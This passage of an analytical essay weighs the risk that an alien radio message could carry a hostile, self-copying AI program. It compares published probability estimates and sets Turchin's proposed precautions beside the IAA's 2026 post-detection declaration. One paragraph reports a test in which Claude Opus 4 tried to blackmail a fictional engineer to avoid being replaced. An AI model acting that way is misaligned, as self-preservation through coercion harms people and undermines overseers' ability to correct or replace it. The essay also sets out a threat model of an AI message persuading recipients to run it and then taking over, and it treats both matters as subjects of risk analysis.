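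Barnett pictured each grabby civilisation as two spheres, one containing the space it has occupied and a larger one containing the space its signals have reached. The script of *Could a single alien message destroy us*, which Barnett first drafted, calls the space between them the "outer shell". We are unlikely to meet grabby aliens in the next thousand years, because their frontier would have to be almost here already, but we could be in an outer shell without knowing it.

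The middle column of the table above gives the shell's size. For probes at 0.9 of light speed, Barnett's post gives 28.1 per cent, a misprint for 27.1. Barnett considers near-light travel the best argument that SETI is safe. He cites calculations by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that a fusion rocket could reach 80 per cent of light speed and a probe launched by electromagnetic coilgun could reach 99 per cent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2018 that our understanding of physics doesn't justify 90 per cent confidence in expansion faster than 0.9 of light speed. If he is right, the shell could be large enough to matter.

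The silence is harder to explain, because according to the model, a grabby civilisation near enough for its signals to have reached us should look larger than the full moon. Barnett has to suppose that its effects are too subtle for our instruments to detect. That might be true of a civilisation that ignores us, but an attacker wants to be noticed, and sending a detectable signal need not take much power. Turchin's working draft quotes Carrigan's calculation that a 1,000-kilowatt transmitter with an antenna the size of Arecibo's could send more than 10 kilobytes a second to a similar antenna 50 light years away. From a million light years, the same rate would take 400 million times the power, which is still only about a trillionth of the Sun's output for each beam. Barnett concluded that grabby aliens either aren't near us or haven't tried very hard to reach us.

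As a possible solution, Barnett suggested that the senders might make the message detectable only to receivers with advanced technology, though he granted that this strained credulity. Karl Jansky detected radio waves from space in 1932, when computers were extremely primitive. If he had found a program, people would have had decades to study it before they could run it. They would detect a faint signal only later, when they had better telescopes and computers that could run the program.

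This would be simple to arrange, at least for a sender aiming at one distant galaxy, where every planet is at roughly the same distance. But it conflicts with Turchin's argument from selection. He expects the strongest signals to spread best, and the attack he describes begins with a beacon that nobody could miss. A hidden signal would explain why we haven't detected one, but it would also remove much of the reason to expect hostile signals to dominate.

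### From 1 per cent to trillionths of a per cent

Turchin reached his LessWrong estimate by multiplying six guesses:

0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0162, or 1.62 per cent

He rounded this to about 1 per cent for the twenty-first century, accurate to an order of magnitude.

Turchin's first number is a 10 per cent chance that other civilisations exist within radio range. He thinks we are alone in the visible universe, and guesses that no more than one star in 10³⁰ could give rise to intelligent life. The visible universe has perhaps 10²³ stars, so on that guess the chance of another civilisation in it is about one in ten million. The 10 per cent is the chance he gives that this reasoning is wrong.

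The objections about decoding apply to Turchin's 90 per cent estimate for technical feasibility. He next estimates a 50 per cent chance that civilisations able to carry out an attack exist in our light cone, counting both those that start one and those that become relays.

The second 50 per cent is the chance that we find the signal while we are vulnerable. Turchin argued that this must be fairly high because we are a typical civilisation, and an attack that typical civilisations didn't notice would be ineffective. This assumes that attacks are effective. He expected the vulnerable period to last about twenty years, until humanity had a powerful AI of its own around 2030. More than four-fifths of that period has passed without a signal. If each year carried the same risk, his method would now give a risk of about 0.3 per cent for the remaining years. But searches have become faster, so the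 later years should carry more of the risk.

The last two numbers are a 90 per cent chance that somebody runs the program and it achieves its goals, and an 80 per cent chance that this kills everyone. Humanity might survive if the program built its transmitter beyond Pluto. Turchin thinks such programs would be rare, because those that used the whole solar system would send stronger signals.

Barnett estimated a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the general objections makes the risk minimal. If none does, Barnett put the chance of extinction through SETI in the next thousand years at 10 to 20 per cent. Multiplying this by the remaining 1 per cent gives an overall risk of 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, which Barnett called "highly non-robust". Spread evenly over the thousand years, this is about a hundred times lower per century than Turchin's figure.

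A commenter on Barnett's post put the risk at trillionths of a per cent, even if grabby aliens are nearby. But the commenter's separate guesses for a message aimed specifically at us multiply to a higher figure, about one in a hundred million. Only an untargeted message has virtually no chance of succeeding by those guesses.

| | Turchin, this century | Barnett, next 1,000 years | Commenter, for a message aimed at us |
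|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable senders exist | 10% × 50% | 1% that no general objection holds | Assumed |
| The message can deliver a working AI | 90% | Not separated | 1% × 10% × 1% |
| We find it while vulnerable | 50% | Not separated | Not estimated |
| People run it and it succeeds | 90% | Not separated | 1% × 10% |
| Everyone dies | 80% | 10–20%, including the steps not separated | Not estimated |
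| Result | 1.62% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.000001% |

The commenter called these numbers mostly meaningless. Two of them, the 1 per cent and the 10 per cent that begin the second row, depend on the senders needing to know human languages and computers. If a message can explain its own simple machine to the recipients, as Turchin proposes, those two objections largely disappear and the result rises to about one in a hundred thousand. The commenter therefore disagrees with Turchin mainly about whether a message could work, while Barnett questions whether anyone is sending one.

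David_Gerard, a commenter on Turchin's post, objected that it "is writing a scary story, then being convinced by how scary it is". He added that people are very bad at ignoring negligible probabilities, and that failing to prove something impossible is no reason to spend effort on it. Turchin, by contrast, writes that even if we are most probably alone, the small probability of other civilisations "dominates the risk analysis landscape".

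Whether a small probability matters depends on how small it is. With about eight billion people alive, Barnett's lower figure means eight million expected deaths, which would justify some precautions. A trillionth of a per cent means less than a ten-thousandth of one expected death. Turchin's principle gives no way to choose between these figures, and Gerard's criticism is fair to the extent that the LessWrong post bases its 1 per cent on confident guesses about things nobody has observed.

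### Turchin's ranking and his later proposal

*Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) ranks a SETI-attack second among alien-related dangers. The greatest danger is that aliens don't exist, because this could mean that something destroys civilisations before they can spread. Turchin and Denkenberger call a SETI-attack the "most immediate" risk from aliens, since we are in the vulnerable period now. They consider the dangers of METI and invasion minuscule by comparison, because SETI exposes us to perhaps ten billion times as many stars as our own messages could reach, and they put the chance of aliens arriving in person this century at about one in 40 million.

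They give no probability for a SETI-attack, so the ranking gives little indication of how likely one is in absolute terms. They also assume that travel near the speed of light is possible, but Turchin writes in his other 2018 paper that an attack would be useless if it is. They list reasons why probes might be slower, including the energy required, damage from interstellar matter and the time needed to make copies.

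In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025), James Miller and Turchin, writing as avturchin, treat Earth as the possible attacker. They argue that if we build a superintelligence that doesn't share our goals, it could spread fastest by sending malicious signals. They propose warning other civilisations now, while we still control the transmitters, never to run anything sent from Earth. The paper omits the conditions Turchin set in 2018. Signals always travel faster than ships, but that doesn't make them the better way to spread.

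A commenter on Miller and avturchin's post estimated that the warning could gain aliens in Andromeda 280,000 years if they refused to run the program, since an AI travelling at 0.9 of light speed would need that much longer to reach them. Another commenter restated gwern's objection, arguing that hardly any aliens would be at the brief stage where such a warning could help them. The reply was that a tiny chance is worth taking when broadcasting is cheap and the possible benefit enormous.

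On the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* dismissed the plan as a "whimsical sci-fi idea". A defender answered that the plan's main purpose is to influence the AI on Earth, which at first won't know whether anyone is listening. The defender compared it to shouting from an open window that Jack is in the room and about to kill you, when neither you nor Jack knows whether the police are outside. The critic replied that the broadcast would still make no difference.

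## Turchin's precautions and the rules SETI astronomers adopted

Astronomers have had voluntary rules for handling a detection since 1989, when the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA) adopted its first post-detection protocol. The IAA revised the protocol in 2010 and 2026. In his 2018 paper, Turchin complained that the 2010 version did little to prevent a SETI-attack, because its main requirement was not to reply. He proposed four levels of defence and drafted additions to the protocol for each.

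### Secrecy, restraint, jamming and delay

The first level is secrecy, meant to keep the number of recipients small. Only the people who found the signal and a few trustees would know exactly where it came from. Nobody should publish the message in full, give it to other scientific institutions or store it on a computer connected to the internet.

Secrecy is difficult because it would have to begin before anyone knew there was something to hide. Garrett points out that a signal may look like a plain beacon until longer observation reveals a weaker, information-rich component. By then the observatories that confirmed the detection will have its position. Astronomers could instead keep every candidate secret, including the many that turn out to be interference, but even that might not work. News of blc1, a candidate that proved to be human radio interference, reached the press while scientists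 were still analysing it.

Turchin's abstract recommends hiding the signal's existence, and he calls the fact of reception the biggest secret of all, but neither of his proposed lines covers concealing it.

At the second level, Turchin wanted the protocol to state that "No one should follow any instructions received as part of any SETI message", and that nobody should run a program or build a mechanism that a message describes. This is the least demanding of his precautions, and it targets the one step the attack requires. Scientists could still study the message and try to learn about the senders, but the precaution fails if a single capable recipient ignores it.

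Taken literally, the wording is also too broad. The solver of A Sign in Space ran a procedure taken from the message, and a message in an efficient error-correcting code would have to include its own decoding program. Recipients are meant to understand even the harmless CosmicOS mainly by running it. A workable rule would have to allow short procedures that people fully understand and forbid large programs that they don't, and somebody would have to decide which programs to allow.

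The third level applies only after somebody has found a dangerous message. Countries would forbid anyone to download it again, post its contents or own instruments that could receive it, and "a special satellite" would jam the signal. Turchin says that success would depend on how strictly governments enforced the ban and how difficult the signal was to receive. A ban on instruments would cover ordinary radio telescopes and, if the signal were strong, private dishes. Jamming would have to block reception all over the world, and the countries operating the satellite would presumably already have copies of the message, which would not reassure other countries. Jamming also would not stop the intergalactic signals that Turchin considers most plausible, in which the senders draw a picture with the stars of their own galaxy, because any sufficiently good optical telescope could photograph the picture.

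Finally, Turchin proposed postponing "any deliberate SETI until the creation of humanity's own superintelligent AI", or at least until people understood AI better. Alternatively, he suggested moving all SETI research to one centre. Alexander Panov told him privately that postponement wouldn't work, and that a united international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin agreed that postponement was unlikely, because few people were interested in the danger, the field had many enthusiasts and independent groups, and even METI had continued, although more people agreed that it was risky.

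Turchin's proposal has another gap because it covers only deliberate searches. He expects that astronomers would discover an intergalactic signal while studying galaxies, and the proposal wouldn't prevent that.

A commenter in *X-risks of SETI and METI?*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave a reason for waiting that doesn't depend on how likely an attack is. We can always resume a postponed search, but we can't unlearn that aliens exist, and that knowledge might itself be harmful. This is a fair point, but it justifies a delay only if we expect to be better prepared by the end.

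### Waiting for our own AI

Turchin expected AI to provide that preparation by working as "an antivirus system for SETI". At the end of 2026, his guess that humanity would have its own powerful AI around 2030 looks reasonable. If it is right, postponement would now mean losing only three or four years of a search that has found nothing since 1960.

But an AI used as an antivirus has to be trustworthy as well as powerful. Cooper mentions a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. An AI that acts like this could not safely decide whether to run another AI. The search would therefore have to wait until people could rely on their AI, and nobody knows when that will be.

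Meanwhile, AI makes some parts of the attack easier. Garrett thinks large language models might make a message easier to decipher than people have supposed, which would increase the pressure to act on uncertain results. The models might also impose human meanings on the data and produce a fluent but wrong reading. People now routinely run AI models whose workings nobody understands, so an alien one would seem less strange than it would have in 2013.

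Other changes make such an attack less likely to succeed. An offer of cures and new energy sources is less tempting to a civilisation whose own AI may soon provide them. An alien program would also arrive on a planet where other AI systems were already running on most of the best computers, so it would have to start with limited computing power.

Turchin isn't reassured, writing that our AI might fail to ban alien messages, or might fall victim to an alien AI that is ahead of it "by millions of years of machine evolution". There is also a mathematical limit, because Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A good AI could still clear some programs and refuse all the rest. It would usually refuse a large and obscure alien program, so the antivirus would in effect enforce Turchin's second precaution.

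Hippke and Learned conclude in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that no quarantine is certain to contain such a program while it is studied. They still advise reading a message, because they consider the risk very small and the potential benefit very large.

### The declaration of June 2026

The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026), dated 1 June, replaced the 2010 version. Under the new rules, scientists who find a candidate signal should ask other organisations to check it with different instruments. They don't have to disclose this work while it is under way. Once they have confirmed the signal, they should promptly tell the public, the scientific community and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. As under the 2010 rules, their report should include the underlying data and any content they have detected.

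| | Turchin's proposals, 2018 | IAA declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the source | Secret, except from the finders and a few trustees | Shared for checking, then reported openly with the data |
| Content of the message | Not published in full or stored online | Published, and archived in at least two places |
| Instructions and programs | Nobody follows or runs them | No rule |
| Listening to the source again | Forbidden if the message is dangerous, and jammed | Continuous monitoring on a protected frequency |
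| Other searches | Postponed, or moved to one centre | No restriction |
| Replies | No addition to the existing rule | None before international consultation |

Turchin and the academy disagree most directly about what to do with a signal's frequency. Turchin wants a satellite to drown out a dangerous signal, while the academy wants international agreement to keep other transmitters from interfering on that frequency.

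*SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) says that a task group had been preparing the text of the declaration since 2022. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) stated in its press release that the process involved more than 350 researchers and practitioners. That is roughly the number of people the task group invited to comment on the August 2025 draft, and 30 of them returned the main form. More than 70 per cent of those who rated the draft gave it at least eight out of ten. The task group decided that nobody should sign the declaration, which records best practice and is not binding. If the academy adopted a rule against running alien programs, that rule would not be binding either.

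The academy said it revised the protocols because of misinformation, harassment of researchers and the spread of SETI beyond radio. In January 2026, Garrett told Cooper that worry about a harmful download was "legitimate", that the new protocols didn't expressly address it, and that their instructions on storing data would reduce the risk indirectly. The final text calls for "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data", but under the same principle, scientists should share all the data with the international scientific community. The principle therefore does much more to preserve the data than to protect the people who read it.

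The rule on replies is stricter. Scientists should send nothing until the United Nations and other representative bodies have discussed whether to answer, under procedures that a separate agreement will set out. In a SETI-attack this rule would come too late, because the program would send the next transmission itself.

The academy could apply the same rule to received programs, so that nobody ran one before an international consultation. This would keep Turchin's most useful precaution without secrecy. The new Post-Detection Sub-Committee, which will advise scientists after a confirmed detection, would be a natural choice to draft the rule. The academy wants the sub-committee's members to come from science, ethics, law, the social sciences and communications, but it doesn't mention computer security.

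### What openness protects against

Astronomers using a single telescope can mistake an equipment fault or a passing satellite for an alien signal. Other observatories can rule out these errors only if they know where to look, so astronomers have a practical reason to share the signal's position. Secrecy would make false alarms harder to catch and give the public less reason to believe a real detection.

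The political reasons are more contentious. In 2020, Kenneth Wisian and John Traphagan argued in the journal *Space Policy* that even a passive detection might lead a state to try to monopolize communication with the aliens, at the risk of war. They recommended that SETI facilities adopt security measures to prevent this. Jason Wright, Chelsea Haramia and Gabriel Swiney replied in 2023 that such a monopoly was technically and politically unlikely, and that sharing data would protect everyone better than security and secrecy.

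Garrett sides with Wright, Haramia and Swiney on openness but notes that their argument concerns a channel of communication. A message with usable content is different, because many parties can receive it independently and still compete to be the first to decode and apply it. Turchin worries about this race. Openness removes one cause of it, since no country has to wonder what its rival has received. But openness also gives everybody the program, and countries still can't tell whether a rival is running it.

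In a paper of October 2026, Garrett keeps openness as the default and judges that "the risks of secrecy exceed the risks of disclosure". Garrett chairs the IAA's SETI committee and led the task group, so the paper is also the clearest sign that Turchin's concern has reached the people who write the rules. Garrett observes that nobody can recall a message once people have copied it widely, and that scientists may have to decide whether to release it before they understand it. Confirming a beacon and deciding what to do with its content are effectively one decision, but a richer signal may require two, and Garrett asks how scientists could separate them and remain open.

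Garrett also asks what evidence should count in favour of a decoding by AI, and what could prevent a company from appropriating the content. Companies and governments are not parties to the protocol. Garrett suggests modelling further guidance on the rules for dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, but recommends no specific measures and calls running poorly understood instructions a "more speculative case". Scientists have already drafted supplementary guidelines on communicating with the public and on the safety of researchers, so the academy could add guidance on received programs the same way.

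*Could a single alien message destroy us* proposes that after scientists confirm a message, a committee would debate whether to release it or to seal it for a few decades and then reconsider. This compromise is milder than Turchin's plan but has the same timing problem, because several observatories would have the data before the committee met.

If a seed AI needs a data centre to learn, restricting computing might work better than restricting information, because far fewer organisations own large data centres than could download a file. But a rule for those owners would require national laws or agreements among the companies, which astronomers can't provide.

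### When running the program might be worth the risk

Turchin also describes circumstances in which people might reasonably run an alien AI. Suppose that 99 per cent of naive civilisations die out, so our own chance of survival is 1 per cent, and that a message has a 50 per cent chance of killing us and a 50 per cent chance of saving us. Running it would then make us fifty times as likely to survive:

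0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50

By this calculation, running the program makes sense whenever it is more likely to save us than we are to survive without it. If we otherwise had a 10 per cent chance of survival, running it would raise our chances only fivefold. At 50 per cent it would make no difference, and at 90 per cent it would cut our chances by almost half.

Turchin offers the 1 per cent as an example. His best argument for such a low number is that finding a SETI-attack would be evidence that civilisations like ours usually go extinct. But this applies only if the message is an attack, in which case the chance that it will save us is far below 50 per cent.

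The 50 per cent is hard to reconcile with Turchin's own ratio, under which honest signals are as common as hostile ones only if there are ten million healthy civilisations for every infected one. Even then, the figure would require every honest signal to contain a program capable of saving us, and many might contain only a greeting. If healthy and infected civilisations were equally common, the chance that a signal was honest would be about one in ten million, and running the program would reduce our chance of survival from 1 per cent to at most 0.00001 per cent.

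The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. The signal repeats, and people could store a copy and decide later. Turchin partly allows for this, since he recommends the gamble only if we can see a catastrophe coming and doubt that we can build a safe AI. But each recipient could decide alone that this moment had arrived, so whoever was most pessimistic about humanity and most trusting of the aliens would run the program first. A hostile sender would have good reason to include Turchin's argument in the message to persuade such recipients.

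In *Could a single alien message destroy us*, the narrator says that even if 90 per cent of alien civilisations are friendly, we might do better to stop listening until we know how to handle a message safely. A commenter disagreed, arguing that AI already endangers us and a friendly message could protect us from other risks. The commenter added that friendly messages might be common, because if we could commit now to sending only friendly ones, we would have reason to think that other civilisations had done the same when they were in our position. But the commenter wasn't sure that this would be a good bargain. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, by Turchin and James Miller, treats listening as a last resort for a civilisation about to create an unfriendly superintelligence.

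Paul Christiano has made a similar argument with a different standard of success. He argues that an alien message could be a "hail Mary" if we are likely to build an AI that doesn't share our goals. He would accept an alien AI taking over the Earth if it served the civilisation that built it, because we would have had no reason to prefer our own civilisation before knowing which one we would belong to. He also thinks that civilisations might cooperate without communicating because they reason alike, with each acting as it hopes the others will. On this view, contact could be good if our prospects of building a safe AI are worse than average.

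This standard is easier to meet than Turchin's because the program only has to be good for its makers. But it still excludes the kind of program Turchin expects to dominate, one that copies itself and may no longer serve anyone. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, is sceptical of Christiano's argument.

The two also discussed whether there is anyone to hear from. Christiano (2018), in *Weird question*, said that noticing distant aliens could be very important. He offered a prize for working out whether we would already have seen a civilisation halfway across the observable universe if it were using a galaxy's resources to get our attention. The prize started at $100 and was to grow by 10 per cent a day, up to $10,000.

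Dai answered that if the aliens could convert a galaxy's mass into energy, they could power a beacon about 75 times as bright as a typical quasar, the very bright core of a distant galaxy, and that surveys would very probably have found it. With a thousandth of the mass, the beacon would still be 54 times as bright as the Milky Way. But astronomers could have missed it, because the survey best able to detect its unusual colour covered only 35 per cent of the sky. Christiano concluded that there were probably no unobserved aliens worth looking for, since a thousandth of a galaxy is a negligible amount to use and somebody would have been willing to use more.
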